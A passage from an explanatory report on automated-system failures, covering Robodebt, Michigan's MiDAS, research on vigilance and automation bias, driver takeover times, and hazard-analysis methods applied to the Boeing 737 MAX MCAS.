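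Some people had been overpaid. Beach describes claimants whose debts, once recalculated without averaging, were at least as large as the amount the government had recovered from them. Reporting income was difficult even for honest people because their pay periods often did not line up with the agency's fortnights. A government is entitled to recover overpayments, and a mismatch in the tax data is a reasonable place to start looking for them.

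When critics attacked averaging in 2017, officials replied that they used it only as a "last resort", after the recipient had passed up a chance to provide better information. They later called it the best available evidence. But the agency could have obtained better evidence, because the law let it demand payroll details from employers. Its officers had done so routinely before the scheme, and the agency stopped because of the cost.

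The expected savings did not appear either. Officials had overestimated the number of debts and their average size. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* puts the cost to government agencies at $971 million, before refunds and compensation.

### Warnings from 2014 to 2019

Government lawyers identified Robodebt's central flaw before the scheme began, whereas designers in the other cases mostly failed to see that an assumption was false or did not pass the information on. In late 2014, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefit policy, advised that averaging income might be inconsistent with the law because entitlement depended on actual fortnightly income. A policy adviser added that debts calculated this way might be wrong. In a January 2015 draft email quoted in The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt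 royal commission final report*, an official described the proposal as "not supported by current policy or legislation", but colleagues later toned down the wording.

In February 2015, the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits and designed Robodebt, told ministers that the scheme would need a change in the law. By early March, the proposal for Cabinet said that no legislation was needed. It did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the government would not change how it assessed income. Cabinet's expenditure committee approved the proposal on 25 March.

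Staff also objected. In early 2016, compliance officer Colleen Taylor wrote to her supervisor and an internal help desk about the debts that averaged income would create, according to The Mandarin. In December 2016, the main association of Australian welfare charities wrote to the minister explaining the error. The Royal Commission thought the government should have abandoned the scheme or changed it drastically at that point, but the government kept averaging people's income for almost three more years.

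The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, might have stopped Robodebt in 2017. Social Services gave his office new legal advice that supported averaging without citing any law or court decision. When he asked for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 document and claimed that the process had since changed to let recipients correct the figures, although the plan had included that opportunity from the start. The Ombudsman reported in April 2017 that the system raised accurate debts "based on the available information", and ministers cited his report for the next two years. He had found that the system followed its rules, much as the Navy's inquiry found that Aegis had "functioned as designed", but the half-year example shows that the system could follow its rules and still produce false debts.

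Recipients could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, where some members set debts aside because averaging alone could not prove them. Human Services followed those rulings in the individual cases but kept averaging other recipients' income. It did not challenge the rulings at the tribunal's higher level, which might have settled the question for everyone, and the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions.

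Solicitors hired by Social Services in 2018 concluded in draft advice that averaging was not permissible, and the department never had the advice finalised. In 2019, when a recipient named Masterton took her case to the Federal Court, Human Services recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, told Human Services that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady income. The government stopped using averaging as the sole basis for debts in November and settled another recipient's case, Amato, in which the court declared such a debt invalid. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) records that, in the class action that followed, the government admitted it had never had a proper legal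 basis for debts based solely on averaging.

In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six people it examined had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the 2015 proposal. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services who had raised concerns about averaging in 2015, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. Neither faces prosecution, because key admissions are not admissible in a criminal trial. The Anti-Corruption Commission cleared the other four, including Morrison. The Royal Commission had criticised him for failing to ask why the need for new legislation had disappeared, and so allowing Cabinet to be misled.

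Deception helped keep the scheme going, and better engineering would not have fixed that. But the deception worked partly because outsiders could not see the calculation. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies document the basis for their assumptions and make the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts. Anyone with the averaging rule and the benefit rates could have worked out the half-year example in a few minutes.

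### Harm, refunds and compensation

Robodebt's harm was less visible than an aircraft accident because it reached households one at a time, and each case looked like a dispute over somebody's income. After an accident, regulators can ground the fleet. Some people first heard of their Robodebt debt from a collection agency, and many paid because they could not prove they owed nothing. The government could also deduct repayments from current benefits or take tax refunds. It twice pursued Katherine Prygodicz, who launched the class action, for more than $14,000, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

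By January 2017, the press was also reporting suicides linked to the scheme. Beach writes of "many documented cases" of deaths connected to a Robodebt. The latest settlement includes close relatives and partners who developed a psychiatric illness because of such a death.

The government had recovered about $751 million from some 381,000 people. In 2020 it announced it would refund them and cancel the averaged debts still outstanding. A first class action settlement in 2021 added $112 million, but Money magazine reports that 54% of recipients got less than $300 and a quarter got less than $50.

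The Royal Commission then made public thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen. Some suggested that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was. Two claimants sought to appeal against the first settlement. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further $475 million. In *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, the Attorney-General, Rowland, described this as part of the largest class action settlement in Australian history. The Federal Court approved it on 23 June 2026. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people had registered.

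Under the class action settlement, people who repaid money they did not owe can take a fixed payment of $1,750. Those who repaid nothing, or whose recalculated debt was at least as large as what they had repaid, can get $1,000 if they show that the false debt caused them a loss. Either group can instead ask for an individual assessment, with up to $50,000 for psychiatric illness and no cap on aggravated damages. People who received a letter but avoided an averaged debt by finding their records get nothing, however long it took them. In October 2026, Services Australia expected the fixed payments to end in March 2027 and payments for individual claims to start in mid-2028 (*New robodebt class action settlement*).

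### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan had made a similar mistake two years before Robodebt began. In October 2013, its unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which looked for conflicts between what claimants and employers had reported. It sometimes spread a worker's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks, making people who had correctly claimed benefits before starting a job appear to have hidden income. The system sent them a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used, and treated a missing reply as grounds for finding fraud. The penalty could be four times the benefit, plus interest, compared with Robodebt's 10%.

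The state later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings from the system's first two years:

| How the agency reached the finding | Findings | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

That makes about 44,000 false findings of fraud, or 70% of the total. The lower error rate in the second row suggests that staff caught some mistakes, although the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases. Even so, more than four in ten findings that involved staff were wrong. Michigan stopped issuing fraud findings by computer alone in 2015 and agreed in 2022 to pay $20 million to settle a class action.

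## Experiments on how well people catch a machine's errors

Michigan's fraud findings were wrong 44% of the time even when staff took part in them. Such records show that people miss a machine's errors, but they don't show why, because the cases differ in so many ways. In an experiment, researchers decide when the machine is wrong and can change one condition at a time. The results suggest that people are fairly good at catching errors they expect and have time to check, and much worse at catching others.

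### Attention during a long watch

From 1948 onwards, the psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments in which people watched for occasional brief signals, and in later work also listened for them. They detected fewer signals after the first half hour. In *Advances in vigilance research*, Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) call this decline one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology.

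How much people's detection of errors declines over time depends on the task. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* cites a study in which detection fell by 15% during 30 minutes of monotonous work. According to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*, half of such a decline typically comes in the first 15 minutes. Demanding tasks can also cause a decline. In *Vigilance decrement and mind-wandering in sustained attention tasks*, people had to respond to most items and hold back on a few. When the task was demanding, they held back correctly 59% of the time at first and 50% by the fourth block of trials. When it was easier, they stayed at about 65% throughout.

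Psychologists disagree about what declines. A watcher may become worse at telling signals from the background (lower sensitivity), or may want stronger evidence before reporting one (a stricter criterion). Researchers calculate sensitivity, *d′*, from the share of signals that people report and the share of non-signals that they report by mistake:

*d′* = *z*(signals reported) − *z*(false alarms)

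Here *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Suppose detections fall from 80% to 60%. If false alarms also fall, from 5% to 1.3%, *d′* stays at about 2.5 and only the criterion has changed. If false alarms stay at 5%, *d′* drops to 1.9. Klein and Feltmate (2025) point out in *The vigilance decrement* that false alarms are rare in many experiments, which makes it hard to tell a change in criterion from a drop in *d′*.

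They also discuss a third possibility, that people stop attending to the display for a while, as the Tempe safety driver did. Mackworth found that urging people to concentrate had no effect. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance reduced or eliminated the decline.

Real failures are far rarer than the targets in laboratory experiments, which often appear about 30 times an hour. One experiment varied the share of trials with a target from 2% to 36%, and people detected a smaller share of the targets when they were rarer. A failure that happens once in a career should be even harder to notice, unless it comes with a strong cue, such as the aircraft's nose suddenly dropping.

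### Trust in a reliable machine

People also check less when a machine is usually right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera of experiments that varied a machine's reliability. Participants wrongly relied on the machine significantly more often when it was consistently highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. A likely reason is that occasional visible mistakes remind people to check.

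This matters for any safety calculation that treats the operator's performance as fixed. In the following example, all the figures are invented:

| | Less reliable machine | More reliable machine |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 10,000 decisions | 1,000 | 100 |
| Share the operator misses | 20% | 60% |
| Errors that get through | 200 | 60 |

The better machine is still safer overall, but a designer who assumes that operators will keep missing 20% of errors will expect 20 to get through, a third of the true number.

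*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) cites a study in which drivers who had first used a more capable automated system carried their trust in it over to other systems. Knowing the rules may not protect people from trusting a machine too much. In 2016 Tesla's then president, Jon McNeill, tested the company's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, and wrote that he had missed exits because he was "immersed in emails or calls", though he knew this was not a recommended use.

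### How long drivers take to take over

When a car's automation reaches its limits, the driver has to take over. Takeover time is measured from the takeover request or the hazard to the driver's first braking or steering. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The 520 group averages reported in these studies had a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. They ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a long tail of slow times.

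The slowest average came from a study that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. People use more time when they have it, so a long takeover time does not always mean that the driver was incapable of a faster one. Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same studies:

| Condition | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 seconds slower |
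| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 second faster |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | 1.41 seconds faster |

The figures for closed eyes and for sound or vibration rest on five or fewer studies each.

These average takeover times are too low because they leave out drivers who never responded. Most participants were in simulators, where nothing could hurt them, so they may have felt less urgency than on a road. But many faced several takeovers in one session and could expect the next.

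Takeovers in real cars are not necessarily slower. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) calculated an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. The manufacturers' averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds.

Drivers taking over from an automated system need time to regain control of the car after they first respond. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, drivers took an average of 3.12 seconds, and at most 5.55, to press the takeover button. They then needed another 3.89 seconds on average to regain control, and the slowest needed 21.2.

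### Why the average is the wrong design figure

*Analysing the effect of gender on the human–machine interaction* reports on about 300 takeovers, in which drivers took back control from a car that monitors the road itself (Level 3). Takeovers took 3.98 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.85 seconds and a range of 1.10 to 16.30 seconds. We can use these figures to estimate what would happen to slower drivers in a hypothetical emergency.

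Suppose that a car travelling at 30 metres per second (67 mph) asks its driver to take over 250 metres before a stationary lorry. The driver can only brake, at 7 m/s². Stopping takes:

30² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 64 metres

That leaves 186 metres, or 6.2 seconds, before braking must begin. The average driver has more than two seconds to spare. The table's estimates of how many drivers are too slow come from a log-normal curve, a common shape for response times, fitted to the reported mean and standard deviation.

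| Takeover time | Share of drivers who take longer | What happens at this time |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 seconds (the mean) | 41% | The car stops 66 metres short |
| 6.2 seconds | 11% | The car only just stops |
| 8.0 seconds | 4% | The car hits the lorry at 62 mph |
| 8.3 seconds | 3% | The car hits the lorry before the driver brakes |

So a design that looks comfortable for the average driver gives roughly the slowest tenth too little time. To cut the share of drivers who react too late to 1%, the request would have to come about 370 metres before the lorry, and to cut it to 0.1%, about 490 metres.

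Even these distances may be too short. According to the fitted curve, a takeover should take 16.3 seconds or longer about once in 3,000 times, but one of about 300 observed takeovers took that long. Drivers may also respond more slowly when they are warned earlier, which would use up some of the extra time. Boeing's three-second assumption had the same weakness, because a single figure doesn't account for the slow responses that cause accidents.

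Researchers sometimes misuse the average too. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes the average of 2.72 seconds as the minimum a driver needs to regain control safely, although many drivers take longer. The paper's road tests showed a worse problem, with two cars giving the driver only about half a second to take over before they left their lane.

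Liang and colleagues propose that a car should predict how long its driver will need in the circumstances and then add a margin. They caution against making the margin too long, because drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm.

### Pilots surprised by emergencies they have practised

Even pilots, who train for emergencies, can respond less well when one is unexpected. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* summarises an experiment in which Casner, Geven and Williams tested 18 airline pilots in a simulator with a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. All 18 responded correctly when the emergencies matched their training. When the emergencies came unexpectedly, the pilots responded more slowly and made more mistakes in the procedures.

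Landman and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, used a stricter comparison. Twenty airline pilots, averaging about 7,000 flying hours, first practised recovering from stalls and other upsets. Each then faced the same stall twice, once when they expected it and once when they thought they were in a test of spatial disorientation and were looking at a sickness scale as it began. Half the pilots had the surprise stall first.

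The pilots had significantly more trouble following the recovery procedure when surprised. A lack of knowledge cannot explain the difference, because they had practised the procedure shortly before. But the pilots were also looking away from their instruments in the surprise condition, so distraction may explain part of it.

In *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) tried to separate surprise, the discovery that events do not match expectations, from startle, a physical and emotional reaction to a sudden threat. They asked 26 professional pilots to classify spoken numbers as odd or even while flying eight simulated scenarios. In one scenario, a bird hit the angle-of-attack sensor and set off a continuous false stall warning, much as happened on Ethiopian 302.

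The pilots answered 49 milliseconds more slowly for each extra point on a five-point startle scale, while surprise had no significant separate effect. The difference between the lowest and highest startle scores would therefore be only about 0.2 seconds. That is far too little to explain the delays on the 737 MAX, but the pilots were sorting numbers, which is much easier than working out which of several alarms matters.

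The false warning slowed pilots about as much as failures that required them to correct the aircraft's movement, even though they had nothing to correct. More experienced pilots slowed down less. Chen and colleagues think startle is probably stronger in a real emergency, since pilots in a simulator know they are safe. The pilots flew alone, so the results do not show how much a second pilot would help.

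### Following wrong advice

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of error that automation bias can cause. People make an error of omission when they fail to act because the machine gave no alert, and an error of commission when they follow its wrong advice. Survey experiments have mainly tested errors of commission.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify military aircraft as friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten aircraft and had either seven or ten seconds for each. They then usually saw advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was correct.

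People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with somewhat more knowledge and experience, then fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn infer that a little familiarity makes people overconfident in AI. These rates measure reliance on AI rather than error, because people who change their answer can be following good advice as well as bad.

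Many participants also could not check the advice themselves. On average, participants got 2.65 of five practice rounds right, when guessing would have given 2.5. People who got every practice round right changed their answers 18% of the time after AI advice, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin later gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point and compared the results with those of 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials and the comparison group in 9.0%, counting trials where the advice was right. In only the trials with wrong advice, the figures were about 8% and 18% after adjusting for differences such as skill in the practice rounds.

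The cadets' training may explain this, but nobody assigned people to West Point at random. The surveys were also three years apart, and neither group faced real consequences for mistakes.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. That figure is doubtful because the analysis seems to include people who already agreed with the correct advice and had no reason to change their answer. The public sample should have produced about 702 × 5 × 4/9 = 1,560 easy trials with AI advice in total, which is close to the 1,592 in the analysis.

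Wrong suggestions can mislead professionals in their own field. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with right suggestions | Correct ratings with wrong suggestions |
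|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap in accuracy between people given correct advice and people given wrong advice combines the benefit of the first with the harm of the second. A study of 223 health professionals, summarised in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, compared each with unaided performance. Correct AI advice helped greatly, while wrong advice made accuracy significantly worse than with no advice.

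Recent trials with language models suggest that doctors can rely too much on a model's advice but can also neglect good advice. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians showed significant automation bias when the model was wrong. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) also reports signs of overreliance. But it describes an earlier trial in which access to the language model GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnoses, even though the model did well alone.

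*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) tested a chatbot in real clinics and found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who had its help and those of doctors who did not. This suggests that the doctors were not simply copying its assessments. The comparison was not designed around wrong advice, so it doesn't show how many of the chatbot's errors the doctors would have caught.

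### What helps, and by how much

Some of the best evidence is for breaks. In an experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, people watched a clock-like dial while responding to flashes of light. When they had a 30-second interruption every five minutes, their detections declined much less and their responses slowed much less. For drivers, the largest measured gains come from a request they can hear or feel and from keeping their hands free.

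Practice also helps. Drivers were one second faster at their second takeover, but the two takeovers were usually close together, so the gain may not last for months. Landman's pilots had also just practised, and surprise still impaired their performance. The researchers therefore recommend including surprise in training, but their experiment did not test whether this works.

Telling people how reliable a machine is has a smaller effect. When Horowitz and Kahn described the AI as extensively tested rather than still in testing, people changed their answers only 1.7 percentage points more often. The West Point cadets responded more strongly, changing 8.5% of their answers after advice from a well-tested source and 4.6% after advice from one still in testing. Neither result shows that such labels prevent mistakes, because the advice was equally likely to be wrong whichever label it carried.

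*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that an AI's explanations do not reliably help people catch its errors and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. The review also reports that people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to verify. This supports design changes that show people the evidence, such as displaying an aircraft's altitude beside its label.

Another remedy is to make people commit to a judgement before they see the machine's. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite research that favours designs encouraging independent checking. Their survey cannot show how much an initial judgement helps, because every participant had to make one. Committing first may also encourage people to cling to a wrong answer, and it takes time that a caseworker reviewing a debt usually has but a driver with six seconds to brake does not.

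## Methods for finding flawed assumptions before and after deployment

MCAS, a software function on the Boeing 737 MAX, lowered the nose when one sensor reported a high angle of attack. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to an unwanted activation within about three seconds. Engineers are unlikely to question an assumption like that unless some step in their work prompts them to examine it. The main methods of hazard analysis differ in whether they start from a function, a part, an accident or a command, and the MCAS case shows what each can reveal.

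### Starting from functions and parts

A functional hazard assessment gives a severity class to each thing a function could do wrong. For MCAS, the two main entries are failing to lower the nose at a high angle of attack and lowering it at a normal one. Analysts can use the method before anyone has chosen the parts, when the design is still easy to change. But the effect of the second entry depends on what the pilots do, so the analyst has to assume how they will respond. Boeing's "major" rating assumed that pilots would cope, and its later analysis started from that rating.

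Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works upwards from the parts. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, describe five steps:

1. Divide the system into components.
2. State what each component does.
3. List the ways it can fail, with the causes and effects.
4. Score each failure from 1 to 5 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores.
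5. Plan countermeasures.

In a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) of the 737 MAX, one row would be "angle-of-attack sensor stuck on a high value". An analyst who traced every effect of that failure would list the stick shaker and the speed and altitude alerts as well as MCAS. FMEA was therefore well suited to exposing the alarms that Boeing's simulator tests left out.

Failure mode and effects analysis is weaker at finding problems caused by combinations of failures, because each row of its table covers one failure, and problems involving components that work as specified, because those components may have no row. The scores can also mislead. When Sulaman and colleagues analysed a car's collision avoidance system, an attacker impersonating a sensor scored 5 for severity but only 1 for likelihood and 3 for detection. Multiplying these gave 15 out of a possible 125, the lowest score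 of the 21 failures and lower than the score for a faulty warning display.

### A fault tree for MCAS

Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed fault trees in the early 1960s for the Minuteman nuclear missile. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) explain in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* that the analyst starts with an accident and works down to its causes. The analyst joins events with an AND gate if they must happen together and with an OR gate if any one of them is enough. Once every branch ends in a basic event, the analyst looks for the smallest sets of basic events that cause the accident.

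For the original MCAS, one such set has only two members: the sensor reads falsely high, and the crew fails to respond in time. At an AND gate the probabilities multiply:

crash rate = sensor failure rate × chance that the crew fails to respond

Suppose the sensor gives a false high reading once in 100,000 flight hours and the fleet flies a million hours a year. These figures and the chances in the first column are illustrative.

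| Chance that the crew fails | Crashes per flight hour | Crashes in the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million | One a century |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million | One a decade |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in a million | One a year |
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 200,000 | Five a year |

The crash rate rises 500-fold from the first row to the last, although the sensor is equally reliable in every row. Even the rate in the first row is ten times the limit of one in a billion for a catastrophe. Drawing this tree would have shown that the design's safety depended on a number nobody had measured.

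Multiplying the chance of a false sensor reading by the chance that the crew fails is valid only if the second figure is the chance of crew failure *given* a false reading. On the Boeing 737 MAX, the false reading also set off alarms that distracted the crew, so a figure from a simulator without those alarms was the wrong one to use.

The same problem affects backup sensors. If two sensors fail independently at the illustrative rate, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But suppose one failure in a hundred has a cause that affects both sensors, such as ice or a repair shop's calibration error. Both then fail once in 10 million hours. If the crew responds half the time, the crash rate is 50 times the limit. An analyst has to think of the shared cause and add it to the tree. The Airbus analysts had considered a scenario with two faulty units and calculated that it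 was acceptably rare, but they missed repeated data spikes from a single unit.

### The false belief behind an unsafe command

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) grew out of the work of Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Leveson writes in *STPA Handbook* that accidents can come from unsafe interactions between components "none of which may have failed". Her method treats safety as a control problem. A controller, whether a computer or a person, uses a model of the thing it controls to choose commands, and updates that model from feedback. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft whose computer switches off the thrusters in flight because it wrongly registers that the craft has landed.

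The analysis has four steps. The first is to name the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. For MCAS, the loss is the death of people on board, and the hazard is that the aircraft dives without a command from the pilots. The second step is to draw a diagram of who controls what and what feedback they get. MCAS commands the stabiliser and receives one angle reading. The pilots command the stabiliser and elevators, feel the column, and see the trim wheel and displays. The diagram also includes Boeing and the FAA, because they control the design and the manuals.

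In the third step, the analyst checks each command against four ways it can be unsafe. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, quote the list from the handbook. Applied to MCAS's command to lower the nose, it gives:

| How a command can be unsafe | The MCAS command |
|---|---|
| Missing | The angle is too high, and MCAS does nothing |
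| Given when it causes a hazard | MCAS lowers the nose when the angle of attack is normal |
| Too early, too late or out of order | MCAS lowers the nose again five seconds after the pilots have corrected it |
| Applied too long or stopped too soon | MCAS moves the stabiliser further than the elevators can offset |

The fourth step is to explain how each unsafe command could come about. For "nose down when the angle of attack is normal", the trail runs back through several false beliefs:

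1. The MCAS software holds a value for the angle that is above its threshold.
2. The value is false because a bird has broken the sensor or a repair shop has miscalibrated it.
3. The software has no means of noticing, because it does not read the second sensor.
4. The pilots do not fully cancel the command, because the alarms suggest a problem with speed or altitude and nobody has told them that MCAS exists.
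5. The FAA official who let Boeing leave MCAS out of the manual still has the earlier, weaker version in mind.

Only row 2 of the table involves a broken or badly adjusted part. Each row suggests a requirement, such as comparing two sensors or telling the FAA about every increase in authority. Boeing's eventual changes correspond to rows 2, 3 and 4: a comparison of two sensors, one activation per event and a limit on movement.

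The first row matters too, because it conflicts with the second. In a paper written from outside Boeing and openly speculative, Bergstra and Burgess (2020), in *Candidate Software Process Flaws for the Boeing 737 Max MCAS Algorithm*, point out that "use both sensors" is an incomplete instruction. If a missing command is the greater danger, MCAS should act when either sensor reads high. If an unwanted command is worse, it should act only when both do. Suppose that each sensor independently gives a false high reading with probability *a* and misses a real one with probability *b*, both small:

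| Rule | Unwanted command | Missing command |
|---|---|---|
| Either sensor is enough | About 2*a* | *b*² |
| Both must agree | *a*² | About 2*b* |

Designers therefore have to decide which error is worse before they can define the second sensor's purpose. Bergstra and Burgess favour adding a third sensor and taking a majority vote, which makes both errors rare. But Airbus, which had three sensors on the A330, avoided a vote because two of them could be wrong at the same time.

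### Comparing the methods on the same system

In several comparisons, STPA found problems that other methods missed. Sulaman and colleagues summarise one on a Japanese cargo spacecraft, in which STPA identified every cause in the fault trees used for certification and added others, including software and design flaws. In another, on a procedure that lets airliners change altitude over oceans, STPA produced 19 safety requirements missing from both official analyses. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner describe a comparison on an aircraft's wheel brakes, which found that the standard aviation process had omitted hazards involving software, people and operations. Teikari, who reviewed the methods for nuclear control systems at the Finnish research centre VTT, also reports cases where STPA found faults that older methods had ignored.

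But as Sulaman and colleagues note, much of this evidence comes from people who developed STPA or worked with its developers. A second analyst also has an advantage if they can see the first analysis.

Their own study tried to avoid this. One author had applied STPA to the collision avoidance system in an earlier project. Another, with 20 years in industry, then applied FMEA to the same documents without looking at the earlier results. The two analyses took about the same time. STPA found 22 hazards and FMEA found 21, with 30 different hazards in all. The paper counts 13 as shared, but its table matches those 13 FMEA hazards to only 11 from STPA, because two of the STPA hazards were broader and each covered two from FMEA. Eleven hazards were therefore found only by STPA and eight only by FMEA.

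That overlap allows a rough estimate of what both missed. Counted in the broader units, FMEA found 19 hazards and STPA 22, with 11 in common. So FMEA found half of what STPA found. If it also found half of everything there was to find, the total would be:

19 × 22 ÷ 11 = 38

About eight hazards would then have escaped both analysts. The true number is probably higher, since obvious hazards tend to appear on both lists. Neither analyst listed a hazard caused by human error. Sulaman and colleagues suggest that the system involved little human input, but it warns the driver first and brakes only if the driver does not react.

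Abdulkhaleq and Wagner ran a controlled experiment in which 21 students looked for software safety requirements. The students worked in three groups of seven, and each group used all three methods, each on a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system.

| Method | Share of all requirements reported | Types of requirement covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
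| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

Part of STPA's lead comes from the extra time. Per minute, it produced about 10% more than FMEA and 45% more than fault trees. The sessions lasted two hours, so the STPA groups may have run out of time. The first column adds up to 100%, which suggests that the researchers counted each list separately, so the experiment does not show how much the lists overlapped. Its results also come from nine group sessions of people with little experience of safety analysis.

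The comparisons support using STPA alongside an older method. They do not show that it can replace one, because in the most independent comparison FMEA revealed hazards that STPA missed.

### Two objections to STPA

STPA produces no probabilities, and Sulaman and colleagues note that it has no step for ranking hazards. Engineers can at least use FMEA scores to order their work. Ranking matters because even a small system can produce a long list. Raeisdanaei and colleagues calculate that one with 20 commands can have 80 unsafe commands and 320 scenarios.

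Leveson's reply appears in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), a thesis she supervised. She argues that probability calculations treat the events that start an accident as independent, when they often share a cause, such as an organisation that has gradually let its standards slip. She also regards high reliability as neither necessary nor sufficient for safety.

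The MCAS fault tree supports her first point, since its result changed 500-fold depending on a figure that nobody knew. But the calculation also showed how much depended on the crew, and a designer cannot tell from an STPA diagram whether a second sensor is enough. It makes sense to use STPA to find the branches and a fault tree to see which ones matter, using a wide range of values for anything people have to do.

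The other objection is that STPA's results depend on the analyst. Its supporters can answer that its fixed questions rely less on what the analyst happens to think of. An analyst who asks "what if this command comes too late?" about every command will find problems that a brainstorm would miss. But the questions apply only to what is in the diagram. If the analyst leaves out the mechanics who fit the sensor, nobody will ask what happens when they skip the calibration check. FMEA and fault trees have the same weakness, so the objection is a reason to have two people work separately rather than a reason to prefer the older methods.

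### Injecting faults and testing crews

Engineers can supplement analysis on paper with fault injection, in which they put a false value into a real or simulated system and record every effect on the rest of it. They choose a fault, such as a frozen, noisy or offset reading, and insert it where the sensor connects. The insertion point affects what the test reveals. Boeing's engineers moved the stabiliser directly instead of feeding in a false angle at the sensor, so the test did not trigger the other alarms.

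The number of possible combinations also limits fault injection. The A330's filter sampled its sensors 25 times a second, so testing every pair of spikes of up to one second each, starting up to two seconds apart, takes 25 × 25 × 50 = 31,250 runs. At three seconds a run, that is about 26 hours. Adding a third spike raises the total to 39 million runs and almost four years. Testing every pair would have been feasible, but someone would first have had to suspect that spikes could come in pairs.

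Simulator sessions with real operators can test the assumptions about people. The crews should resemble the people who will use the system, meet the fault without warning and face every alarm that comes with it. Even then, such tests are much better at disproving an assumption than at confirming one. If none of *n* crews fails, the true failure rate could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*:

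| Crews tested, none of which failed | Failure rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 20 | 15% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

The last row is what a manufacturer would need to justify treating an otherwise catastrophic failure as major, and nobody can test that many crews. But one failure among a few pilots is enough to show that the failure rate is unlikely to be tiny. Boeing had such a result in 2012, when a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond.

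### Near misses in service

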